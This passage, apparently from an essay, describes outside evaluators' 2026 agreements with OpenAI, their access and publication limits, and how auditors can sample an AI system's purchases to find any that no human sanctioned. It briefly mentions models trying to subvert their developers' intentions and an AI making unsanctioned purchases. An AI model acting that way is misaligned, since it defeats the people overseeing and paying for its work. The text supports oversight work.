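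NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders of six AI and chip companies promised in a White House document to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two months later, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use, which is similar to what an auditor would ask about drift.

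But OpenAI keeps considerable control. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons and can choose which employees Apollo speaks to. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it can publish something based on those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo can still say that it refused.

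Companies have secrets worth protecting. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes their fear that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. That might prevent leaks, but it could also discourage staff from raising concerns.

Tests of a model's behavior are hard to interpret, even when testers have full access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make the results informative outside the specific settings of the test. An audit of usage records avoids some of this difficulty because auditors check what the systems did and who approved it, rather than predicting what the systems might do next.

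The logistics firm would have no outside evaluator like Apollo or METR, but it might have an ordinary financial auditor, who already checks whether invoices are genuine. The auditor could also pick 50 purchases at random and ask which human wanted each one and why. If 5 percent of all purchases were unsanctioned, a sample of 50 would include at least one about 92 percent of the time. If only 0.5 percent were unsanctioned, the chance would fall to 22 percent, so the auditor should also check all the largest purchases.
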